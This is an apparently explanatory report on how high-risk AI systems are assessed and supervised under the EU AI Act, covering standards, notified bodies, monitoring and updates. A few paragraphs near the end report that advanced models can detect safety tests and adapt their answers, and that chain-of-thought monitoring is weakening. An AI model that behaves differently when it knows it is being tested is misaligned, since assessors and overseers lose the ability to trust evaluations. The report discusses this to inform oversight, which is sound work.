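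They conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work under the Act. This is convincing for a law that covers both exam scoring and tumour detection, but less so for any single use, because dermatologists could presumably agree on a minimum sensitivity for melanoma apps. Until they do, a notified body can tell a provider that its reasons for choosing a pass mark are poor, but has no official figure to offer instead.

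### What one self-certification found

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, assessed a working system, improved it and assessed it again. The system is part of RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam films the viewer's face and the story on screen changes according to whether the viewer looks angry, afraid, calm or surprised. There were no harmonised standards to assess it against, so they used a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue is a detailed questionnaire covering fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. They assessed reliability and fairness, and left other subjects out for lack of time.

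The developers of the original software had abandoned it, so the researchers rebuilt it as a starting point. Their version classified 54% of the validation images correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. Further testing showed that although the model's top answer was often right, it gave all four emotions almost equal probability. Its confidence in its answers was only about 27%, when an even split would give 25%. Its entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability across the emotions, was 1.38 out of a maximum of 1.39.

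The researchers then built a larger network, added images, and labelled the faces by sex, race and age:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Confidence | 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

Accuracy was 70% for women and 66% for men. It was nearly 70% for white people, 67% for Asian people and 62% for African Americans. It was only 46% for people aged 70 and over. The researchers could not find more images of older people, who are not the installation's main audience, so they recorded this as a known limitation. They concluded that the system met the catalogue's criteria for both subjects.

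The improvement is probably real, but the table makes it look clearer than it is. The researchers changed the data along with the model, so the two accuracy figures come from different sets of images. They also used software to assign the demographic labels, and any labelling errors carry over into the comparison between groups. Confidence of 78.7% is also not clearly a good result when accuracy is 68.2%. If the confidence figure is an average over all answers, the model has gone from far underconfident to about ten points overconfident. Buscemi and colleagues' map includes a test for this, called calibration, which compares a model's confidence with how often it is right.

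The pass marks are also open to question. The researchers required at least 60% accuracy and judged a gap of almost eight points between racial groups acceptable. They may have had good reasons for choosing these figures for an art installation, but neither comes from the AI Act or a harmonised standard.

Autischer and colleagues say they did not carry out a legal conformity assessment. The Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard, completing it is not one of the procedures in Article 43, and the study left out much else that the Act requires, such as a quality management system. Self-certification, however thorough, would also not be enough for now. Emotion recognition is one of the biometric uses in Annex III, so its provider would need a notified body, like the maker of the football cameras.

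The study's most useful implication is for internal control, under which a provider need only examine its file. The file on the original emotion software contained accuracy figures and tables of errors. These could all have been correct, and a reviewer who read only the file would still have missed the problem.

### The state of the standards

Harmonised standards should supply much of what is missing. JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, is responsible for writing them. National standards bodies appoint the committee's experts, who write a draft. Anyone may comment on it during a public enquiry, and the Commission assesses the finished text before deciding whether to cite it in the Official Journal.

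JTC 21 missed both its deadlines in 2025. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, before the first deadline. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission also ruled out using the existing international standard on AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, as a shortcut, because it was unsuitable for Article 17.

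Only EN 18286, the standard on quality management, has been both published and cited by the Commission. CEN and CENELEC published it in July 2026, and the Commission later cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert. It gives providers no presumption of conformity on accuracy, data or human oversight.

The standards still in draft, marked "pr", include prEN 18228 on risk management and prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness. The accuracy standard matters most for the melanoma app and the emotion software. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to cover how to select, measure and validate metrics and what to document, but not which errors are acceptable. Standards committees usually avoid such questions, and scientists in many fields don't agree on the answers. JTC 21 is also preparing technical reports on accuracy in computer vision and language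 processing, but the researchers doubt these will go further.

If they are right, the accuracy standard may not meet the Commission's own checklist, which requires that a standard leave no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests be reproducible and objectively verifiable. A standard that requires providers to choose a suitable threshold and justify it would make their reasoning easier to inspect, but two providers could follow it faithfully and set very different thresholds.

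Tests could also come from Article 15(2), which requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness. In April 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues were unsure whether anyone was developing them.

### Private committees and public rights

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, objects to leaving this work to private organisations and complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. The complaint rests on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that people who write part of the law, especially law that affects fundamental rights, should have to work in the open. It wants the committee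 to publish its minutes and its experts' affiliations, and it wants consultants to name their clients. It also claims that a few large companies dominate the work.

ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European trade union confederation, says that all ongoing standardisation projects are confidential. The committee's code of conduct forbids participants to reveal, without consent, who said what or whom the speaker works for. The Commission told the Ombudsman that even it could see only which national body had appointed each expert.

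In its defence, the Commission says it controls the process before, during and after drafting. It writes the request, seven of its officials follow the committee as non-voting observers, and it can refuse to cite a poor standard. The European Parliament and member states can formally object to a standard once the Commission has cited it. Drafts have no legal effect, so the Commission believes the court's reasoning about access doesn't extend to them.

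To show who takes part, the Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is weak evidence against the complaint, because outsiders cannot check the answers against a list of affiliations and an independent expert may be a consultant with corporate clients. Corporate Europe Observatory wants to know whether the independent experts have such clients.

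There is better evidence that other groups at least take part. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, chairs the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group and contributed to EN 18286 from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. EU grants cover most of such organisations' costs, but the Commission concedes that they still find the process long and expensive. Employees of large technology companies are less likely to have that problem.

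The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She also made suggestions and encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. Her decision addresses whether the Commission did its job properly, but an ombudsman can't settle the political question of whether such a committee should handle questions of rights at all.

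The Commission distinguishes legal requirements, which it checks, from technical content, in which it says it has no power to interfere. The classifier shows how hard the two are to separate. Where to set its alarm level looks like technical content, but it determines how many people go undiagnosed and how many are wrongly flagged. If the committee avoids such decisions, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect, each provider will make them, rather than elected politicians, with even less public scrutiny than the committee gets.

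The Commission could instead adopt common specifications under Article 41, which would leave the decisions to a public authority. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it was not planning any, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate and might issue guidance to fill gaps in the meantime. Guidance would help providers choose their tests but, unlike common specifications, would not give them a presumption of conformity. Common specifications would not make it easier to choose a pass mark, but voters would know who was responsible for the choice.

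### Evidence from sandboxes and real use

Providers can also gather evidence under official supervision. In a regulatory sandbox, a provider develops and tests a system for a limited time under a plan agreed with a public authority. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the provider did and learned. Under Article 57, notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take the report positively into account, but it doesn't replace the conformity assessment.

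EPRS notes that each member state should have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027. The duties for listed uses begin four months later, so sandboxes that open at the deadline will come too late for many of the first assessments.

Buscemi and colleagues reasonably worry that sandboxes in different countries will test the same requirement in different ways. They propose their map as a common structure for test plans and exit reports, so that a notified body in Spain could understand a test done in Sweden. They also expect the EU's AI Factories and its Testing and Experimentation Facilities, which offer companies technical help with testing, to play a growing role. Two AI Factories supported their research, so they are not neutral on that last point.

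Article 60 allows providers to test systems with listed uses in real conditions outside a sandbox. The market surveillance authority must approve the plan, and participants must normally give informed consent. It must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's output, so an employer testing an unassessed CV tool could not, for instance, reject real applicants based on its output.

Zanon Diaz and colleagues describe a cautious way to run such a trial on a production line. For two or three months, the AI examines every item, but human inspectors continue to make the decisions and nobody on the line sees the AI's results. Engineers then compare those results with the inspectors' decisions, and begin formal validation only if the AI has performed as well as they expected. Because the items are real, the trial includes lighting conditions, dirt and unusual cases that a prepared test set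 may lack. It might also help with models that behave differently when they detect a test.

A trial comparing the classifier with a clinic's doctors may still include too few people with the condition to measure sensitivity precisely. A clinic that examined 50 people a day for 60 working days would see 3,000 people, of whom about 30 would have the 1% condition. If the classifier found 27 of them, its true sensitivity could still plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 98%. The comparison also depends on the doctors being right. If they and the classifier both miss a case, the classifier's miss will count as a correct answer, and the clinic may discover the mistake only when the patient falls ill.

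## What is assessed after deployment?

Some failures appear only in use, so the AI Act provides for three kinds of checks after release. The provider monitors every high-risk system it has supplied. A notified body that has issued a certificate returns to audit the provider, and reassesses the system before renewing the certificate. Public authorities can open an evaluation when they have reason to think a system presents a risk. At every update, the provider also has to decide whether the changes are so large that the original assessment no longer covers the system.

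### The provider's own monitoring

Under Article 72, in the consolidated text from Osborne Clarke, the provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout its lifetime, even if nothing has gone wrong. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and they must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155* page, monitoring should help providers improve their systems and correct faults in good time.

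For the CV tool, the easiest data to collect are the least useful. An employer soon notices if the tool recommends somebody unsuitable, but if it ranks a good applicant two-hundredth, nobody interviews her or discovers the mistake. To find such errors, recruiters would have to read a random sample of low-ranked applications without seeing the ranks. The provider could require this in the instructions for use, which deployers have to follow, although customers who bought the tool to save time may object to the extra work.

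Under Article 20, a provider that finds its system no longer complies must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply. A recall also applies to copies already in use, and for software, disabling those copies can be enough.

The provider must write a monitoring plan before release, as part of the technical documentation. The Commission was going to impose a binding template by February 2026. The European Parliament and Council replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template so that providers could adapt their monitoring to their own organisation. These are due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for listed uses begin. Makers of medical devices and other regulated products can add the AI elements to an existing monitoring plan if the result protects people equally well.

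Because of this flexibility, providers of similar CV tools may measure different things, which makes it harder for an authority to see that one tool performs worse than the others.

### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. The Act recognises four kinds:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health;
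- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; and
- serious harm to property or the environment.

An incident counts even if the system contributed to it only indirectly. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one, and for a death, suspicion is enough. The Act also sets outer limits, counted from the day the provider (or, where applicable, the deployer) becomes aware of the incident:

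| Type of incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement affecting people in several member states | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A provider that does not yet know enough for a complete report can send an incomplete one first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A company that retrains its model every month therefore needs to keep the old versions. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures.

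These deadlines suit accidents better than gradual harm. If software shuts down a power station, it is clear when that happened. But discrimination by a CV-screening tool may show up as slightly worse results for women one month and clearly worse results the next, which makes it hard to say on which day the company became aware of it.

The AI Act requires the provider of the tumour software to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because medical device law has its own rules on reporting deaths and injuries. Providers that build a system on their own general-purpose model generally report to the Commission's AI Office.

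### Return visits by a notified body

The company behind the football cameras can expect its notified body to audit it again even if nobody complains. Annex VII requires "periodic audits" but does not set their frequency. The notified body checks whether the company still applies the approved quality management system and gives the company a report.

The notified body must reassess the system under the applicable procedure before it extends the certificate. For the cameras, this must happen at least every four years.

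Between audits, the company must tell the notified body before making any change to the cameras that could affect their compliance or intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether to require a new assessment or to examine the change alone and issue a supplement to the certificate. The maker of the CV tool decides for itself whether a change requires a new assessment. For the tumour software, the 2026 amendment adds the audits but not this rule on changes, so its maker follows medical device law when it wants to change the product.

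If the notified body finds that the cameras no longer meet the requirements, it gives the company a deadline to correct them. If the company misses the deadline, the notified body suspends, restricts or withdraws the certificate, and informs the authority that supervises notified bodies. The company can appeal. Only a public authority, not the notified body, can order a system off the market.

### Inspection by public authorities

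Under Article 79, a market surveillance authority must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. That reason might come from an incident report or from a complaint, which anyone may submit.

The provider must give the authority full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data that the authority needs. The authority can also demand the source code, but only if it needs the code to judge conformity and other checks have proved insufficient. A body that enforces fundamental rights law, such as an equality body, can ask the authority to organise technical tests if the documents do not show whether someone has broken that law. These tests could help an applicant who suspects a CV tool of discrimination but cannot test it herself.

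If the system does not comply, the authority tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days, or less if product law sets a shorter period. If the company fails to act, the authority can prohibit or restrict the system on its national market, or have it withdrawn or recalled. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object. If none does, the measure counts as justified under the Act, and authorities elsewhere in the EU must take appropriate measures too. If any does, the Commission decides whether the measure is justified.

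Under Article 82, if a system complies with the Act but still presents a risk, the authority must require the company to remove that risk. A successful conformity assessment therefore does not guarantee that a provider can keep selling its system. Authorities can also re-examine a provider's claim that its system is exempt from the high-risk class, and the provider faces a fine if it misclassified the system to avoid the requirements.

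### When an update needs a new assessment

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. Such a change requires a new conformity assessment, even if only existing customers continue to use the system.

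Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The description must cover the planned changes to the system and its performance, and the technical means of keeping it compliant. Monthly retraining by the provider may not strictly be "continuing to learn", but the result should be the same because the definition of a substantial modification already excludes planned changes.

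Suppose the company behind the CV tool plans to retrain it every month on recent applications. The company commits in the documentation to changing only the training data. It will release a new version only if the tool ranks no more than 10% of well-qualified women and no more than 10% of well-qualified men too low, and the two rates differ by no more than three percentage points.

| Month | Women ranked too low | Men ranked too low | What happens |
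|---|---|---|---|
| January | 8% | 7% | The company assesses and releases the tool |
| February | 9% | 7% | It releases the retrained version without a new assessment |
| March | 10% | 6% | The gap is four points, so it keeps the February version |
| April | 9% | 7% | It wants to sell the February version for choosing staff to promote, and needs a new assessment |

The February retraining needs no new assessment, even though it may have changed every parameter in the model. In April, the company does need one to use the unchanged software for promotion decisions. Annex III lists these decisions alongside recruitment, but the company tested the tool on job applications, and those tests are little evidence of how it would evaluate existing staff.

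If the company released the March version anyway, it would depart from its own plan. Whether it needed a new assessment would then depend on whether the four-point gap affects compliance. The Act sets no maximum gap, and under internal control the company makes that judgement itself.

If the plan's limits allowed each version to be one percentage point worse than the previous one, the error rate for women could rise from 8% in January to 19% in December without any single update breaking the rule. Sensible limits are therefore set relative to the version the company originally assessed. A small monthly test can also make a version look better than it is. With 100 well-qualified women in the test set, a version that really ranks 12% of them too low has about a one-in-three chance of showing an error rate of 10% or lower. Testing a new version every month makes it more likely that at least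 one result will be misleadingly good.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called the predetermined change control plan. Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and once it has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. The device must keep its intended use, so a step like the one in April would also need a new application in the United States.

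A notified body performs a comparable review for the football cameras, since the documentation it examines includes the planned changes. No outsider reviews the planned changes to the CV tool. This difference from the American arrangement is significant because a company that sets its own limits has an obvious reason to make them generous.

### When an updated system becomes a different one

Ferrario (2026) argues in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* that these rules rest on an unstated theory of identity. To decide whether an assessment still applies, someone must decide whether the updated system is still the same one.

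Ferrario's main example is software that a hospital uses to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. Twelve healthcare institutions have licences for it. An outbreak of respiratory disease affects mainly older people, and the patients no longer resemble those in the training data. The provider retrains the model every night for about a month. It also adds fairness constraints and a feature that explains what would have changed a patient's priority. The hospital's engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable, so the provider insists that the system is the same, but many clinicians disagree, and some no longer trust it.

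To settle the dispute, Ferrario adapts a theory from the philosophy of artefacts and describes an AI system by three features:

- its function, here sorting patients;
- its "trustworthiness profile", meaning the requirements that define proper functioning, such as accuracy, fairness and explainability; and
- its "trustworthiness level", a single measure of how well it meets those requirements at a given time.

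A system remains the same as long as its function, profile and measured level all stay the same. The triage software still sorts patients, but the fairness constraints and explanations have changed its profile. Ferrario concludes that it has become a different system, unless the provider planned the changes in advance and the measured level has not fallen.

This explains well why stable accuracy is not enough to decide whether a system is new. As a legal test, though, it is probably too strict. Taken literally, it would treat even an improvement in the level as creating a new system, whereas the Act's test is whether a change affects compliance. The single measure also has the same drawback as the F-score, because an increase in accuracy could hide a decrease in fairness.

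Under Article 25, an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, so the hospital might have to carry out a conformity assessment itself because of its engineers' work. The European Parliament and Council clarified in 2026 that the original provider must then supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give targeted technical access for testing.

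Ferrario also asks when two systems in use at the same time count as the same system. In one example, a vendor offers two airports face-recognition systems with the same underlying models and accuracy, but charges much more for the faster one. The officials buying them consider the two identical for their purpose. A similar question could arise with the triage software. If one hospital discovers a fault, the other eleven need to know whether they are using the same system. Ferrario finds no criterion in the Act for deciding this for stand-alone systems.

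Under Ferrario's test, the answer for the airports depends on whether the documentation lists speed as a requirement. Because the vendor writes that documentation, the vendor has considerable influence over the outcome. Ferrario recommends that providers state intended purposes precisely enough to test, and that they report trustworthiness in a standard form that others can audit and compare. Both steps would reduce this problem.

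### General-purpose models and agents

Providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have duties under Chapter V of the Act, which does not require a conformity assessment. The Commission can evaluate a model and request that its provider restrict, withdraw or recall it. A conformity assessment is required only when someone builds a high-risk system on the model. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the model and the system are therefore regulated separately, often with different companies responsible for them.

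AI agents plan and carry out a series of actions with little human involvement. Testing them before release is less informative than testing a melanoma classifier, partly because agents can do so many things. Nannini and colleagues describe recruitment agents that screen CVs, rank candidates, interview them by chat, arrange further interviews and draft rejection emails. If an agent can choose among ten actions at each of five steps, there are 100,000 possible sequences of actions, even before counting differences between applicants. Testers can try only a small share of the situations the agent will encounter.

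An agent may also change its behaviour without retraining, because it stores information from earlier tasks and adjusts to feedback. It is often unclear whether such a change is an adaptation the provider anticipated or a substantial modification. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. This seems right, but much depends on what counts as tracing, since a provider that records every action, limits what the agent remembers and regularly repeats its tests may be able to show what has changed. Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers begin by listing all of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

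If the CV tool's maker uses another company's language model, an update to that model may also alter the rankings, even though the toolmaker has released nothing. The definition of a substantial modification is not limited to changes made by a particular party. The exception for planned changes is little help because the toolmaker can hardly describe in advance what its supplier will do. The toolmaker can ask the supplier for a fixed version of the model and notice of updates, then repeat its tests before switching to a new version.

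The Act requires a written agreement on the information, technical access and other assistance that the supplier will provide. Since the 2026 amendment, breaching this duty can lead to a fine. If an authority investigating the tool cannot obtain information about the model, it can turn to the AI Office, which must supply within 30 days whatever information it considers relevant.

Assessment is also difficult because some models can detect tests. OpenAI says its newer models can often do so, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that detects a test may give the answers its evaluators expect. Unrealistic data or responses from simulated tools can reveal that it is a test.

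A model that notices it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently, but an assessor who sees only good test results can't tell whether the model would behave as well outside the test. Some testers of the most advanced models also say they now get far less time for testing before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

Checks during use are important because developers cannot yet guarantee that their AI systems will always behave as intended, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Recent incidents, one of them during AISI's own testing, show that systems sometimes do not. These checks are also becoming harder. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill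 and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind AISI's findings, that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. A provider that relies on such a monitor to meet its duties under Article 72 would therefore need to check periodically that the monitor still works, for example by planting known misbehaviour and measuring how much of it the monitor catches.

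These findings concern the most advanced models, so among high-risk systems they apply mainly to agents and other systems built on recent general-purpose models. A simple classifier for images of moles, for example, cannot detect whether it is being tested.

### Systems already on the market

Many systems will not have to meet these requirements for years, if at all. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system released before the relevant start date only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. As worded, the exemption covers monitoring and incident reporting as well as the conformity assessment, but not the Act's bans. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

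The exemption also covers copies sold later. The European Parliament and Council explain in the amendment's recitals that the exemption depends on when the first unit of a "type and model" lawfully reached the EU market. If a company sells its CV tool to a single employer in November 2027, just before the duties for listed uses begin, it can still sell the same tool to others in 2029 without a conformity assessment. This spares companies from recertifying established products, but it also rewards them for launching before the deadline and then keeping the design unchanged, even where a redesign would make the tool fairer.

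It is less clear what happens if the company retrains the tool every month. Article 111 refers to "significant changes" in design, while the recital says that the design must remain "unchanged", and neither explains whether new training data alter the design of a model. The company never carried out an initial conformity assessment, so it can't rely on a plan for future changes from that assessment. Versions adapted for individual customers again raise Ferrario's question about simultaneous systems, because the Act does not define when two pieces of software belong to the same type and model.

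## Who carries out the assessments, and who supervises them?

The provider answers most questions about its system first. It decides whether the system is exempt, whether an update needs a new assessment and, for most listed uses, whether the system passes. Other bodies can overrule it, and each of them has a supervisor too:

| Body | Part in the assessment | Who supervises it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Assesses its own system or applies to a notified body | The notified body, if there is one, and the market surveillance authority |
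| Notified body | Assesses systems for a fee and issues certificates | The notifying authority |
| National accreditation body | Examines the competence of assessment bodies | Its government, with reviews by accreditation bodies from other countries |
| Notifying authority | Designates and monitors notified bodies | Its member state, although the Commission can question its decisions |
| Market surveillance authority | Checks systems on the market, and replaces the notified body for some public-sector systems | Its member state |
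| AI Office | Does both jobs for certain systems built on general-purpose models or part of very large platforms | The Commission, to which it belongs, and the EU's Court of Justice |

### Providers and the companies that resell their systems

Under internal control, the person who assesses the CV tool does not have to be independent of the team that built it. At a small company, the engineer who trained the model could also examine the file and approve it. Product law is stricter in places, with conditions that have no equivalent in Annex VI. Under some variants of modules A and C, a manufacturer can use its own laboratory for the required product checks only if the laboratory is accredited and takes no part in designing the product.

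An importer must verify that the provider has carried out the assessment and drawn up the technical documentation, and a distributor checks for the CE mark, the declaration and the instructions. Neither has to test the tool, so they may notice a missing assessment but probably not a poor one.

### What a notified body must be

Notified bodies are mostly private companies, and the provider pays for their work. Under Article 31, in the consolidated text from Osborne Clarke, a notified body must have legal personality under the law of a member state, carry liability insurance unless the state assumes the liability, and keep what it learns about its clients confidential.

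It must also be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Neither its managers nor its assessors may take part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk systems, although the body may use an assessed system that it needs for its own operations. The rules specifically name consultancy as a threat to independence, so a company that had advised the maker of the football cameras on how to rebalance its training photographs could not then certify the cameras. Even under these rules, the body has a commercial relationship with the camera company, which chooses it and pays its bill.

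The notified body must have permanent access to enough staff who know the relevant types of AI, the data and computing involved, and the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. The Act does not define how many staff are enough. The body may subcontract work if the provider agrees, but it stays responsible for the result and needs enough expertise of its own to judge the subcontractor's work. For example, it could hire a university laboratory to test the cameras in the rain, but someone on its own staff would have to be able to tell whether the test was sound.

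### Accreditation

Each member state has one national accreditation body, which checks whether assessment bodies are competent. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at the German accreditation body, describe it as a non-profit public authority that oversees private assessors. Accreditation is the preferred way for a would-be notified body to prove its technical competence, but it isn't compulsory.

Several international standards could be used to evaluate the assessment bodies. ISO/IEC 17020 is for inspection bodies, 17021-1 for bodies that audit management systems, 17025 for laboratories, and 17065 for bodies that certify products, services and processes. Neither the EU nor the member states have chosen one for assessments under Annex VII. The association of European accreditation bodies, European co-operation for Accreditation, has recommended ISO/IEC 17065, but the recommendation is not legally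 binding. The association reasons that Annex VII assessors examine the technical documentation as well as audit the quality management system, and that examining the documentation is part of product certification.

The choice affects what an assessor has to prove. A body accredited only to audit management systems has shown that it can check whether the camera company follows its procedures, but not necessarily that it can tell whether the cameras recognise the right people. ISO/IEC 17065 also requires that someone who took no part in the evaluation make the final certification decision, which is a useful safeguard when an assessor has worked with a client for months.

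For AI in regulated products, the recommended standard depends on the procedure in the product law. It is 17065 for most procedures, but Jacobs and colleagues found exceptions, mainly for module H, the audit of the full quality system, which the laws on recreational craft and radio equipment both offer. In several such cases the accreditation bodies recommend 17021-1 and add that auditors must know enough about the product to make professional judgements about it. In three other cases they recommend the inspection standard, 17020, without an added requirement.

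These exceptions made sense for conventional products, but an auditor's knowledge of boats, which is enough to judge a hull, is little help in assessing a neural network that steers the boat away from swimmers. The AI Act's own competence rules should address this once the auditor's employer is designated under the Act. Until then, much depends on how carefully authorities check existing notified bodies for knowledge of AI.

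### How a body becomes notified

A company can issue certificates under the AI Act only if a notifying authority has designated it, even if it is accredited. Every member state must have at least one notifying authority. The authority may not offer assessments itself or sell consultancy on a commercial basis. The officials who decide on a designation must be different from those who examined the applicant. A member state may leave the examination and monitoring to its accreditation body.

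The procedure runs as follows:

1. The company applies in the country where it is established and specifies the types of AI system it wants to assess.
2. It attaches its accreditation certificate. As the European Union (2024) provided in the original text of the Act, a company without one must instead supply all the documents that the authority needs to verify and monitor its compliance with Article 31.
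3. If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states.
4. They have two weeks to object if the company is accredited, and two months if it relies on other documents.
5. If nobody objects, the company may start work. The Commission gives it an identification number and includes it in its public list of notified bodies.

A designation in one member state is valid throughout the EU, so the camera company could use a notified body in Portugal to sell to clubs in Poland.

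The notifying authority continues to monitor the notified body and can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. The Commission investigates when it has reason to doubt a notified body's competence, and can itself suspend or withdraw the designation if the member state fails to act. A withdrawal could cause problems for the camera company even if it had done nothing wrong. Its certificate would normally stay valid for nine months, but only if the national authority confirmed that the cameras posed no risk and another notified body took responsibility for them.

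Authorities in up to 27 countries will apply the same conditions, and some may be more lenient than others. In its November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission said it was preparing guidelines on the competences assessment bodies need and the procedure for designating them.

### Codes for types of AI

A notified body may assess only the types of system for which it has a designation. The European Parliament and Council added a list of codes to the Act in 2026, as Annex XIV, to define those types. There are 22 codes in three groups:

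- Eleven codes beginning with AIP refer to the product laws in Section A of Annex I, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. The numbering starts at 0102, because machinery, formerly the first entry, has moved to Section B.
- Three codes beginning with AIB cover biometrics: remote identification (0201), categorisation (0202) and emotion recognition (0203).
- Eight codes beginning with AIH describe the technology. They include separate codes for rule-based expert systems, for machine learning on text, and for machine learning on images and video.

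Authorities can combine a code for the use with one for the technology. For the football cameras, the natural combination is AIB 0201 with AIH 0204, the code for images and video. The tumour software would need AIP 0111, the code for medical devices, with the same technology code. This design is sensible because an assessor may know how to test neural networks but not CT scanners, or the reverse.

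The newest technologies get the broadest codes. AIH 0301 covers all generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models, so the same code applies to a program that drafts medical reports and one that produces synthetic speech. AIH 0401 is for "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". But most current agents run on a general-purpose model, which AIH 0301 already covers, so a careful applicant would ask for both codes. The Commission can add, withdraw or move codes through secondary legislation, and it may have to do so soon if agents become common in regulated products.

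Most high-risk agents won't need a notified body, so the agentic code will matter less often than its name suggests. The recruitment agents that Nannini and colleagues describe, for example, fall under internal control, as the CV tool does, regardless of how many actions they can take.

### A shorter route for existing notified bodies

Many companies that will assess AI in products are already notified bodies under product law. The European Parliament and Council have made it easier for them to be designated under the AI Act too. A company designated under several of the Section A laws has to apply only once under the Act, and it can reuse documents and certificates from its earlier designations.

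A company can also apply once for designation under both product law and the AI Act, and go through one combined examination, but only where the relevant product law provides for this. Legislators may still have to amend these laws sector by sector to make the option available.

The new Article 43(3) also temporarily lets existing notified bodies assess high-risk AI in the products they already handle, even if they have not yet been designated under the AI Act. An authority must already have checked, as part of their notification under product law, that they meet the Act's rules on independence, consultancy, professional integrity and AI expertise. A company notified for toys in 2015 may struggle to show this, because there was little reason then to check its knowledge of machine learning.

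These companies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. It is less clear when their temporary powers end. According to the recitals, the powers last for 18 months from 27 July 2026, so they would end in late January 2028. The article itself sets only the application deadline and gives no end date for the powers.

The duties for regulated products begin on 2 August 2028. If the recital is right, the temporary powers will run out six months before the first compulsory assessments must be complete, and a notified body still waiting for its designation would have to stop work just as demand peaks. If the article is read literally, that body can probably continue while the authority considers its application. The literal reading seems better, since a recital can't override an article, but manufacturers would be wise to ask their notified body well in advance when it expects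 to be designated.

Biometric systems have no such shortcut, so the camera company needs a notified body with a full designation under the AI Act. The company's duties also begin eight months earlier, on 2 December 2027.

### Market surveillance authorities as assessors

The market surveillance authority for regulated products is generally the one that already inspects them. For AI that banks use in financial services, it is generally the financial supervisor. Member states choose the authorities for most other uses.

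The market surveillance authority also carries out the assessment before release in one situation. It acts as the notified body when police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use a biometric system that needs third-party assessment. In most countries this will probably be the data protection authority. For systems intended for EU institutions, the European Data Protection Supervisor acts as the notified body.

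This arrangement keeps sensitive information about police methods within public bodies and removes the commercial relationship between assessor and client. But the authority that approves the cameras before release must also investigate them if they later misidentify people, and if it finds a serious fault, it may have to admit that its own assessment was inadequate. It also needs staff who can test face recognition, and some small regulators will not have them.

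The rule doesn't cover software that estimates whether a visa applicant is a security risk. This software appears in point 7 of Annex III and isn't biometric, so its provider uses internal control. Providers of tools that help police judge the reliability of evidence also use internal control. No public authority has to examine either kind of software before officials start using it.

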